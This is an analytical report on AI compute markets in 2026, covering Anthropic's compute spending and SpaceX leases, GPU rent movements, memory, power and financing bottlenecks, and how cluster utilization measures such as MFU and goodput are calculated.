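Anthropic's accounts show how much a leading lab will spend to get compute quickly. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based partly on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was 1.72 times this expense, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute.

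These ratios imply that compute cost Anthropic about $5.6 billion in the second quarter. The short-term purchases were therefore larger than the whole increase of $4.3 billion between the two quarters. Anthropic would have had little reason to pay a premium if it could comfortably have waited for the capacity in its enormous long-term contracts. Compute was evidently worth more to the company in the summer of 2026 than the prices in its older contracts suggest.

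Anthropic could also afford to pay more rather than wait, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. When investors give several labs this much money at once and the number of chips can't grow quickly, the labs will bid up rents. High rents may therefore reflect plentiful money as well as scarce chips.

Much of the short-term compute may have come from SpaceX. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 costs $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). If Anthropic paid this every month of the third quarter and counts the lease as short-term, SpaceX accounted for $3.75 billion of the $5 billion.

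Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the whole payment were for this site, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 an hour for the equivalent of one H100, more than twice the one-year contract price in April. The true premium is smaller because the deal also covers part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI still suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual rate.

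Constantin cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. These problems gave SpaceX a reason to rent out the site, since they made the GPUs worth less to it than to a competitor. A lab that rents out compute may have too much of it, or may be unable to use that particular site well.

The payments have since grown. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the agreed capacity. After early 2027, Anthropic's agreement can end on 90 days' notice. Google's contract with SpaceX runs until June 2029.

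### The fall in November 2026

Rents on several chips fell in the autumn. The figures below for Ornn's index come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), except the peak rents, which are calculated from the percentages.

| Chip | Date of peak | Peak rent | Late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October | About $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |
| H200 | 11 November | About $7.80 | $6.53 | 16% |
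| B200 | 8 November | About $9.95 | $9.07 | 8.8% |

B300 rents fell furthest, but if older chips are better evidence of whether a shortage is easing, the 16% drop in H200 rents within two weeks is the most important number here. It calls for some caution, because Ornn's H200 price is more than twice the $2.74 that EconoTimes gives for the H100. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two indexes probably cover different parts of the market.

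SpaceX cut its prices at about the same time. SemiAnalysis told clients that the company had lowered the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Small customers had been paying extra because they could not find chips elsewhere, and the cut gave them roughly the same rate as Anthropic and Google. But the old price was well above even the peak of Ornn's B200 index, so the cut of up to 35% partly brought an unusually high price closer to the market rate. SpaceX also has many short leases and expects a large delivery of new chips in 2027, which gives it more reason than most providers to fill its data centres early.

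SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price for the chip. Anthropic may need less compute, or it may have better chips on the way. Sacra's profile lists $69.8 billion of commitments that fall due in the 12 months after September, an average of $17.5 billion a quarter, which is far more than Anthropic's compute expense in the third quarter. A lab with that much capacity on order has little reason to keep renting expensive old chips.

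Anthropic's executives told analysts in November that the SpaceX agreement would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted far more capacity, as IT之家 reports. Both companies have an interest in how investors see the agreement, since Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

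A new American rule may have contributed to the fall. It stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia, and SemiAnalysis expects some of those chips to go to the United States instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes this forecast and JPMorgan's estimate that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The rule makes compute cheaper for American labs and scarcer for Chinese ones without adding to the world's supply, so falling rents in the United States don't show that the shortage is easing elsewhere.

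There are also signs of weaker demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say some startups are quietly trying to offload capacity. One would expect this when hoarding ends. Companies that took more GPUs than they needed during the shortage can release them once they are confident of getting more later, which pushes rents down further.

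The fall is small compared with the rise before it. Parekh puts B200 rents 48% above their level in late August. The evidence so far suggests that the shortage eased in November but had not ended. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and argued in the spring that rents were more likely to rise than fall, so its report of a cooling market deserves some trust.

### What rents say about research

The leading labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, but their purchases have a large effect on its price. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 600,000–700,000. The world had 12–16 million in operation, depending on how long new chips take to install. Google's and Meta's AI labs together probably had about 15% of the total. The rest served smaller AI companies, openly available models, and older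 uses such as selecting the posts and advertisements people see.

GPU rental prices depend on who wants the next available chip. They rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole.

SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in early 2026 largely to people using AI, especially coding agents and tools that generate images and video, so even the labs' own demand is not mainly evidence about research. Rents could have risen just as much if no lab had wanted to run more experiments.

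When the rental price of an H100 rises from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, a lab with a fixed budget for experiments can run 28% fewer of them. An experiment that uses 1,000 H100s for ten days, or 240,000 GPU-hours, costs $564,000 instead of $408,000. The increase also affects a lab with an older, cheaper contract if it can sublet its chips, because it gives up the higher rent when it uses them itself.

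The rent is therefore a rough minimum for what a lab expects its least valuable experiment to be worth. It does not show whether the lab would gain more from another dollar of compute or another dollar of researchers' time. If demand from chatbot users doubles rents, a lab will drop the experiments that aren't worth the higher cost. Compute will then look more valuable to research, even though nothing about research has changed.

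GPU time may be worth much more to a lab than its market rent. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has described making "tough trades" between projects because of a lack of compute, according to gmays. A lab that could rent as much as it wanted at the going rate would only have to decide whether each project was worth the money. Having to choose between worthwhile projects suggests that OpenAI could not get more chips quickly, or could not get them in the large connected clusters it needed.

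The revenue a lab gives up by running an experiment instead of serving customers may not have risen with GPU rents. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices plunged in 2026 while GPU rents rose. He attributes the drop to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage surged, but growth in customers' spending slowed sharply. If token prices halve and a GPU produces as many tokens per hour as before, a lab gives up half as much revenue by using it for research. But if better software has doubled that output, the lab gives up as much as before.

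## Which part of the compute supply chain is scarce?

High GPU rents show that working machines are scarce, but a shortage of any one input can cause that. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the dies with data. Advanced packaging joins the two. The finished chip needs a server, a building and electricity, and someone has to finance all of this before customers pay. In late 2026 the evidence of a shortage is clearest for memory.

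### From packaging to memory

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's chip components went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips. Packaging was the first bottleneck. From late 2024 to early 2025, the four companies used nearly all the suitable capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates this work. The shortage eased after about a year, as TSMC expanded during 2025 and the four companies' share fell to 80–85%.

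HBM became scarce in the meantime. The four designers took nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025, even though American export controls had largely removed Chinese buyers from the market. Logic wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, were easier to get. AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced ones, so their designers could outbid makers of phones and PCs. Outbidding them will become harder as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to a newer manufacturing process and AI takes a larger share of the capacity.

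Epoch AI also estimated the cost of each part of each chip from financial disclosures, supplier filings and analysts' reports, then multiplied it by the number of chips produced each quarter. The ranges below show how far a component's share could move if its cost were at one extreme and all the others were at the opposite extreme.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 | Range, late 2025 |
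|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Logic | 14% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 7–12% |

Memory's share of the cost probably did grow to nearly two-thirds, since Epoch AI's ranges for the two dates do not overlap if only the cost of memory is uncertain. But a larger share does not prove scarcity. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than twice as much as the H200, so memory's share could have grown even at a constant price. Better evidence of scarcity is that all three HBM manufacturers had effectively sold out, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix.

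### How a missing component raises the rent

A worked example shows why the effect on rents can be much larger than the component's cost. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre owned by an American hyperscaler costs a total of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, counting 24% of the purchase price of the servers and 13% of the price of the building as annual costs. If each GPU and its share of the server draw 1.8 kilowatts, which is about right for the Nvidia systems Epoch models, a GPU costs $15,300 a year, or $1.75 an hour.

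The market research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, according to Sean's *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (2026). If the GPU has as much HBM as a B300, its memory would then cost $8,520 instead of $3,850. Spread over the life of the server, the increase adds only 13 cents per GPU-hour. Even if Nvidia raised the GPU's price by four times the extra memory cost, that would add only 51 cents per GPU-hour.

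But if there is too little memory, manufacturers also build fewer GPUs. Suppose the industry ends up with 20% fewer GPUs than it otherwise would have, and rents rise until demand falls to match supply.

| Case | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| No shortage | $1.75 |
| Dearer memory, with only the extra cost passed on | $1.88 |
| 20% fewer GPUs, if a 1% higher rent cuts demand by 1% | $2.19 |
| 20% fewer GPUs, if a 1% higher rent cuts demand by 0.5% | $2.73 |

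At a rent of $2.19 an hour, a GPU's owner earns 44 cents an hour more than the GPU costs. If that margin lasted for the server's whole life, a buyer could pay up to about $8.60 per gigabit for the missing memory and still break even. This shadow price would be about five times the market price of $1.67. The 44 cents could go to the memory maker, Nvidia or the cloud company, depending on which has the most bargaining power.

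A shortage of chip packaging would raise GPU rental prices as much as a shortage of electrical transformers that took the same number of GPUs off the market. Finding the cause therefore requires the prices and delivery times of the individual components.

Actual rents, such as about $9 an hour for a B200 and the $11 Google pays SpaceX, are far higher than those in the example. Some of the gap arises because the model assumes a hyperscaler's cheap finance and a paying customer for every hour. But if the servers lasted three years, the cost would be only $2.67 an hour, and if they were also rented out only half the time, it would be about $5.30 per rented hour. Most of the gap is therefore probably a scarcity premium.

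### Memory prices and rationing

The forecast rise in HBM prices only partly reflects a move to HBM4, a newer and more expensive generation. TrendForce expects HBM4 to make up 51% of shipments and nearly 60% of revenue in 2027, which implies an average price of about $3 for the rest. That is still 80% above the 2026 average for all HBM.

Demand must also be growing. In 许's *高盛存储专家会*, an account of an October 2026 Goldman Sachs webinar, TrendForce's experts forecast that HBM revenue would rise by more than 230% in 2027. With prices 122% higher, that implies selling about 50% more memory.

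The shortage extends to DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, because HBM is made of DRAM chips and uses three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage would account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expected their total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027, which implies that they would spend more than twice as much on memory as in 2026 and 9% less on everything else.

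That forecast now looks too high. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that TrendForce lowered its estimates of 2027 memory revenue in November. Some cloud companies had begun to cut their orders for server memory and storage. Others quickly took up the DRAM, so it remained scarce, but flash storage was heading for a surplus.

DRAM prices are rising more slowly as well. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast that prices will rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, but only 0–5% a quarter by the second half of 2027. This slowdown may not mean that the shortage is easing. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments, and that industry sources expect supply from the leading ones to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters.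 Since TrendForce expects total DRAM output to grow in 2027, these cuts probably fall on customers without long-term agreements.

Such agreements cover 60–70% of supply, according to TrendForce experts cited by 许, and buyers who want more than the agreed amount have to negotiate a higher price. The average contract price therefore understates what an additional gigabit is worth. Buyers also had to commit early, because manufacturers had settled much of the 2027 allocation by August 2026, according to Han's *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (2026).

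New DRAM factories will take longer to help than TSMC's packaging expansion did. TrendForce's experts expect no effective increase in DRAM capacity before 2028, because manufacturers lack cleanroom space and face long waits for equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix can each add 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, but Samsung will use most of its new capacity for HBM. In October TrendForce expected DRAM prices to keep rising into the first half of 2028. By late November its central forecast was that prices would begin to fall broadly in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026).

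Chip designers could ease the memory shortage sooner by using less memory per chip. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that designers are considering HBM stacks with eight layers instead of twelve. The same supply of memory chips would then fill 50% more stacks. Each gigabit would cost 10–20% more, because every stack needs its own base chip, but the memory bill for a GPU would still fall by 20–27%. These GPUs would be less useful for models that need a lot of memory, so counting GPUs would overstate the gain in compute.

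### Electricity and buildings

The best official price signal for electricity comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for more than 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. In the July 2026 auction, which covered the year beginning in June 2028, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard required, a shortfall of about 4% (PJM, 2026).

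Regulators cap the price, so it does not show how severe this shortage is. OPIS's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* notes that the price reached the cap for the third auction in a row, at $325 per megawatt-day. That was 2.5% lower than in the previous auction, but only because the cap had fallen. Modo Energy's *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction* calculates that the price would have been $555 without a cap.

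*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost to data centres, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total over four auctions. PJM's methods may also have raised costs. *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimates that the model's errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If this is right, the reported shortfall is also unreliable, since it depends on the same model.

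Even a large increase in the price of electricity would barely affect the cost of compute. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a one-gigawatt data centre spends about $590 million a year on electricity, or 7% of its total cost. It would pay $135 million a year at PJM's capacity price for all the power it might need, and $231 million at the uncapped price, a difference of about 1% of its total annual cost.

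Delays in getting power are much more expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes 60% of the cost of such a data centre to servers, or about $5.1 billion a year. If the servers arrive three months before the power does, the owner loses about $1.3 billion, more than the electricity bill for two years. An operator in this position would be willing to pay several times the normal price for electricity, so power prices can be normal even when there is a severe shortage of sites with power.

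Delivery dates are a better guide to the scarcity of electrical equipment than prices are. In the Bernstein estimates cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, generators and turbines account for about 6% of a data centre's capital cost, and transformers for about 5%. Doubling the price of transformers would therefore raise the total by only about 5%, but a site without them cannot open.

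A company can partly avoid these delays by building in several places at once. For Anthropic's expansion, the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing 1.43 gigawatts of capacity at five sites, whose developers already had land, permits and access to power. Companies also favour states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The article describes 30 gigawatts of AI demand as manageable in the United States and China, but that would be half of France's generating capacity.

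### Is money the real bottleneck?

Some cloud companies say that the scarce input is capital. The Information makes this case in an article introducing a panel of executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which need a lot of money to buy GPUs. On this view, customers pay high rents partly to avoid the upfront cost of buying GPUs themselves. The executives have an obvious interest in persuading investors that the industry needs more money.

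Anthropic's expansion suggests the opposite. According to Epoch AI, investors committed $34.5 billion in debt to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected and repaid last, and it pays 8.5%.

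The difference in interest rates is too small to explain high rents. Repaying a five-year loan in equal annual instalments costs only 8% more at 8.5% than at 5.75%. A cautious lender can have a larger effect by lowering the advance rate, the fraction of the purchase price it will lend. With $1 billion of its own, a cloud company can buy $5 billion of GPUs at an advance rate of 80%, but only $2.5 billion at 60%.

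Lenders have reasons for caution. Reuters reports that banks and investors value chips and the surrounding infrastructure at less than Nvidia does (*Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom*, 2026). A lender that seizes a GPU cluster also has to keep it running. McNulty points out that the cluster's value depends on maintenance and on staff who know its quirks, neither of which a lender can easily assess (*Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, 2026).

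If cloud companies with little cash buy fewer GPUs, however, the total supply shrinks only if nobody else buys the rest. A general shortage of money would leave chip and memory makers with unsold stock and push down their prices, but memory makers had buyers for most of their 2027 output by August. Google's rental from SpaceX is also evidence against the credit explanation. Google is financially strong enough that its guarantee of Fluidstack's rent payments reassures lenders, so it is unlikely to be renting because it cannot afford to buy chips.

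Large loans remained available in November. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) describes how another company buys the chips and SpaceX pays quarterly to use them for five years. The lenders went ahead despite worrying that SpaceX might send their collateral into orbit. For now, finance probably limits smaller cloud companies more than it limits the leading labs.

This could change as projects grow. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave them more dependent on outside money. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reports that the Federal Reserve has raised interest rates and that investors have become more sceptical. A supplier's guarantee can make a viable project cheaper to finance,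 but Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). OpenAI therefore still has to find the site, the electricity and the first lenders.

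## What does cluster utilization show?

A company's chips may do little useful work even after it has bought them, financed them and found power for them. Utilization figures can help show whether chips are scarce, since a lab with idle GPUs would seem to have no need for more, but their meaning depends on the measure used. "Utilization" can mean at least four things, and the same cluster can score over 90% on one measure and under 20% on another.

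### Four measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Allocation ratio | GPUs claimed by jobs ÷ GPUs available |
| Active time | Time a GPU spends running any program ÷ total time |
| Goodput | Running time that produces lasting progress ÷ total running time |
| Model FLOP utilization (MFU) | (Tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (GPUs × peak operations per second per GPU) |

A GPU counts as allocated once a job claims it, even if the job does nothing. The rental GPUs that sold out in early 2026 were fully allocated, whether or not their tenants used them. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) notes that a higher allocation rate does not necessarily mean more effective output.

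Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports active time as GPU utilization. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) explains that this measure can be badly misleading. An A100 has 108 processing units that work in parallel, and a program that keeps just one of them busy can register as 100% utilization.

Goodput accounts for failures and restarts. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) calculates a version of it as

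1 − (start-up time + number of failures × recovery time) / total time.

Suppose a 30-day run takes two hours to start and fails 100 times, and each failure wastes half an hour, including time spent repeating work. The run loses 52 of its 720 hours, so its goodput is 93%. If each failure wasted only a minute, goodput would be 99.5%.

MFU is the arithmetic a model requires as a share of what the hardware could do in theory. NVIDIA (2026) traces the measure to Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) approximates training compute as six operations per token for each parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 10 billion parameters per token needs 60 billion operations per token. The report puts the peak speed of its B300 GPUs at 2,250 trillion operations a second, enough for 37,500 tokens. If each GPU processes 9,000 tokens a second, MFU is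 24%.

Three of the measures can be multiplied to estimate how much of a cluster's theoretical capacity does useful work. If jobs have claimed 85% of the GPUs, goodput is 90% and MFU is 40%, the result is

0.85 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 31% of peak.

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would then do as much arithmetic as about 3,060 GPUs running at peak speed. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, multiply similar measures to monitor Google's AI chips (TPUs). Active time should be left out of the calculation because MFU already falls whenever a GPU pauses. Goodput should also be left out if the MFU figure is averaged over the whole run, including failures.

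MFU also depends on how it is calculated. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the chip's slower 16-bit peak, so its MFU can exceed 100%. Miscounting the model's operations can also have a large effect. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, found a training job at Nvidia that reported an MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the company's best, while the GPUs' own counters showed 26%.

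### Why MFU is far below 100%

GPUs spend much of their time moving data rather than doing arithmetic. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, cited by NVIDIA, matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations but took 61% of the time. The rest of the time went to simple steps with little arithmetic, such as rescaling numbers. MFU in that study could not have exceeded about 61%, even if every multiplication had run at the chip's full speed.

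Training on many GPUs adds delays because the chips have to exchange results and wait for one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rough figures of 10–15% for communication on 64 GPUs and 15–25% for idle time when a model's layers are split into four consecutive stages.

Reinforcement learning lowers MFU much further. The model first generates its attempts at a task, called rollouts, one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast memory can supply the model's parameters. Some attempts are also far longer than others, so GPUs that finish early wait for the rest. *TAILROLL* (2026) found that rollouts took 50–76% of each training step and that the systems generating them were idle for 17–57% of that time. In the experiments of *TIDE* (2026), each step wasted 17–40% of its GPU-hours because some GPUs sat idle and others worked inefficiently.

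In *RollPacker* (2025), rollouts took about 70% of each reinforcement learning step and training took about 22%. If MFU were 40% during training, 5% during rollouts and zero the rest of the time, it would average 12%. A lab whose MFU falls as it does more reinforcement learning may therefore have no more spare GPUs than before.

Serving customers also leaves arithmetic units idle. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) studied 155,410 GPUs that the Chinese technology company Alibaba uses for its own services. Jobs that respond to users in real time used a median of 6% of a GPU's processing capacity. But generative models often filled the GPU's memory, leaving no room for a second job.

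### Published figures

The table compares MFU in recent training reports and company clusters with two older results. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a fairly small language model trained on up to 512 GPUs. Nvidia's figures come from hardware counters that closely track MFU.

| Training run or cluster | MFU |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 38–43% |
| Beam, pretraining in normal operation | 21% |
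| Beam, including slow periods after restarts | 18% |
| EngGPT2, main training phase | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| EngGPT2, mid-training | 8% |
| Nvidia, average for language model training | 17% |
| Nvidia, best-tuned runs | 30–40% |
| xAI, spring 2026 | 11% |

The xAI figure comes from an internal memo described by The Information, which put the company's fleet at about 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival called 11% appallingly low, but said that most competitors struggled to get above 40%. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, contrasts xAI's 11% with 43% at Meta and 46% at Google. Those numbers match the old results for Llama 3 and PaLM, which came from carefully tuned training runs, not company-wide averages. Nvidia's 17% is a fairer comparison, and it suggests xAI was inefficient but not extraordinarily so.

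xAI's utilization was probably low partly because it had more computing capacity than it needed. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design* cites reports that Colossus 1 had more capacity than users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, required. Anthropic was willing to pay well for the same machines, so low utilization at one lab is compatible with a shortage across the industry.

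A low MFU can also point to a shortage of engineers. If a lab with 100,000 GPUs raises its MFU from 20% to 25%, it gains as much computing power as it would from adding 25,000 GPUs at the old efficiency. Renting those 25,000 GPUs would cost about $515 million a year at the March 2026 one-year H100 rate of $2.35 an hour. If the lab lacks the few dozen extra engineers it would need to make this improvement, it is as short of engineers as it is of chips. Some low figures can't be improved so easily, though. EngGPT2's 8% resulted partly from ways of processing the data that slowed the hardware but improved training.

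Goodput is usually much higher than MFU. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on a larger system spread over several data centres. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), about half of the lost time went to automatically reorganising the system around failed chips, which took tens of seconds each time. The other half went to rare cases in which automatic recovery failed. Changes in method can also reduce goodput. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) attributes one decline partly to bugs in a new feature for training on long texts. A lab that often changes its methods should expect more such interruptions than one that reuses established ones.

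Large training runs also use GPUs more steadily than small experiments do. *SAKURAONE* (2026) found that, in a cluster one organisation used to develop language models, GPUs in jobs of 17–32 servers were active 98.4% of the time at the median. Small jobs spent most of their time below 20% utilization, probably because researchers often keep a GPU for the next attempt while they debug code or study a result.

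### Idle machines or waiting researchers

A lab can keep its GPUs busier by making researchers queue for them. The simplest model of a queue has one cluster that runs one job at a time, with jobs of varying length arriving at random. If the cluster is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait is

ρ / (1 − ρ) job lengths.

Dorsey and Kafonek, who manage computing at the video AI company Runway, derive this formula in *Borrowing the Night* (2026). Each additional job in the queue is ρ times as likely as the one before it, so the expected backlog is ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …, or ρ / (1 − ρ). On average, a new job waits for four others when the cluster is 80% busy and for 19 when it is 95% busy.

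The utilization a lab chooses implies a value for its researchers' time. Let λ be the number of jobs that arrive per hour, μ the number the cluster can complete per hour, c the hourly cost of each unit of μ, and w the cost to the lab of delaying one job by an hour. The average number of jobs waiting or running is λ / (μ − λ), so the total hourly cost is

cμ + wλ / (μ − λ).

The cost is lowest when w = c(μ − λ)² / λ. If M = cμ is the hourly cost of the whole cluster, this simplifies to

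w = M(1 − ρ)² / ρ.

The last column of the table applies the formula to a cluster that costs $10,000 an hour, about the rent of 4,000 H100s.

| Time busy | Average wait, in job lengths | Implied cost of an hour's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $5,000 |
| 80% | 4 | $500 |
| 90% | 9 | $111 |
| 95% | 19 | $26 |

A researcher who earns $1 million a year costs about $500 per working hour. If each delayed job holds up one such researcher, a lab that keeps its cluster 80% busy values researchers' time and compute at roughly their prices. At 95%, it values compute much more than researchers' time, and at 50%, much less. The comparison is crude because researchers have other work to do while they wait. Managers may also have ordered the chips years earlier, in which case current utilization reflects their forecasts more than their preferences.

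Larger clusters can stay busy with shorter queues, because random fluctuations in demand partly cancel out. Dorsey and Kafonek describe a rule of thumb that the spare capacity a cluster needs grows only with the square root of its workload. They estimate that about 70% utilization is safe for four GPUs, compared with more than 95% for 400. But safe utilization depends on how many jobs fit at once. With a safety factor of 1, the rule allows a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to be 99.7% busy if every job uses one GPU, but only 73% busy if every job uses 10,000. A lab that runs very large experiments may therefore need to keep many GPUs idle, unless it can schedule the experiments well in advance.

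Interruptible jobs make it easier to keep machines busy without long queues. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes Runway's system with an example in which three teams have reserved 152 GPUs but are using only 88. The system lends the other 64 to lower-priority experiments and stops those experiments when the owners want their GPUs back. It raised Runway's utilization by more than 20 percentage points, although a team may have to wait 20–30 minutes to get its GPUs back. At night, when customer demand can fall to less than half its peak, Runway also uses the spare GPUs for research.

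Alibaba similarly raised the share of its GPUs allocated to jobs from 68% to 93% by adding low-priority jobs to its high-priority ones. The added jobs run at a discount because Alibaba can interrupt them, so they are probably worth less per GPU-hour than the high-priority ones. More chips may therefore add little value even when a cluster is nearly full. Pressure to look efficient can also lead teams to run even less valuable work. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of The Information's reporting, mentions that some teams reportedly reran completed tests to improve their usage figures.

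### Queues alongside idle GPUs

Jobs can wait in long queues even when much of a cluster's computing power is unused. In the autumn of 2024, Sheinberg and colleagues monitored 319 GPUs at a university. The median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs, yet only 29% of the cluster's processing capacity was in use. Users had to reserve whole GPUs, and half of the jobs used less than 5% of the processing capacity they had reserved. *DeepShare* (2026) found average compute utilization of 19.8% at another university, where jobs queued because their groups had reached fixed quotas. Either more GPUs or better rules for sharing the existing ones would have shortened both queues.

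Idle GPUs can also be unusable because of where they are in the cluster. Large jobs at Alibaba need GPUs that share a network switch, because communication between switches is slower. Li and colleagues calculated that Alibaba's idle A100s could have run eight more jobs of 128 GPUs each if location didn't matter, but none if each job had to use GPUs on a single switch. Other idle GPUs were unusable because jobs had already taken all the CPUs in the same server.

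Wongpanich and colleagues report that Google deliberately leaves some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly. Even so, in every job-size category, jobs with all the chips they needed occupied more than 95% of capacity. This suggests that a well-run cluster needs little idle capacity, although Google achieves some of that efficiency by interrupting medium-sized jobs.

Ordinary companies seem to have far more slack. In a VentureBeat survey of 385 people at organisations with at least 100 employees, 79% said their GPUs were idle at least half the time. 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) attributes this partly to panic buying during the earlier shortage. Most of these companies still planned to add or replace AI computing platforms within a year. Of those, 90% were considering public clouds and companies that sell access to models, and only 8% were considering larger private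 clusters. Their employees want to use frontier models, which the idle GPUs cannot run because the labs don't release them. The survey therefore shows slack in the world's stock of chips, but little that a frontier lab could easily use.

### Chips without power

Utilization figures usually leave out chips that are not yet running. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) suggests that the same problem may explain why Microsoft had slowed its data centre construction earlier that year. If the company in the earlier example had 2,500 GPUs in storage as well as its 10,000 working ones, its useful output would be 24% of the peak for all the chips it owned,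 rather than 31%. To increase that output, it would need more powered buildings rather than more chips.

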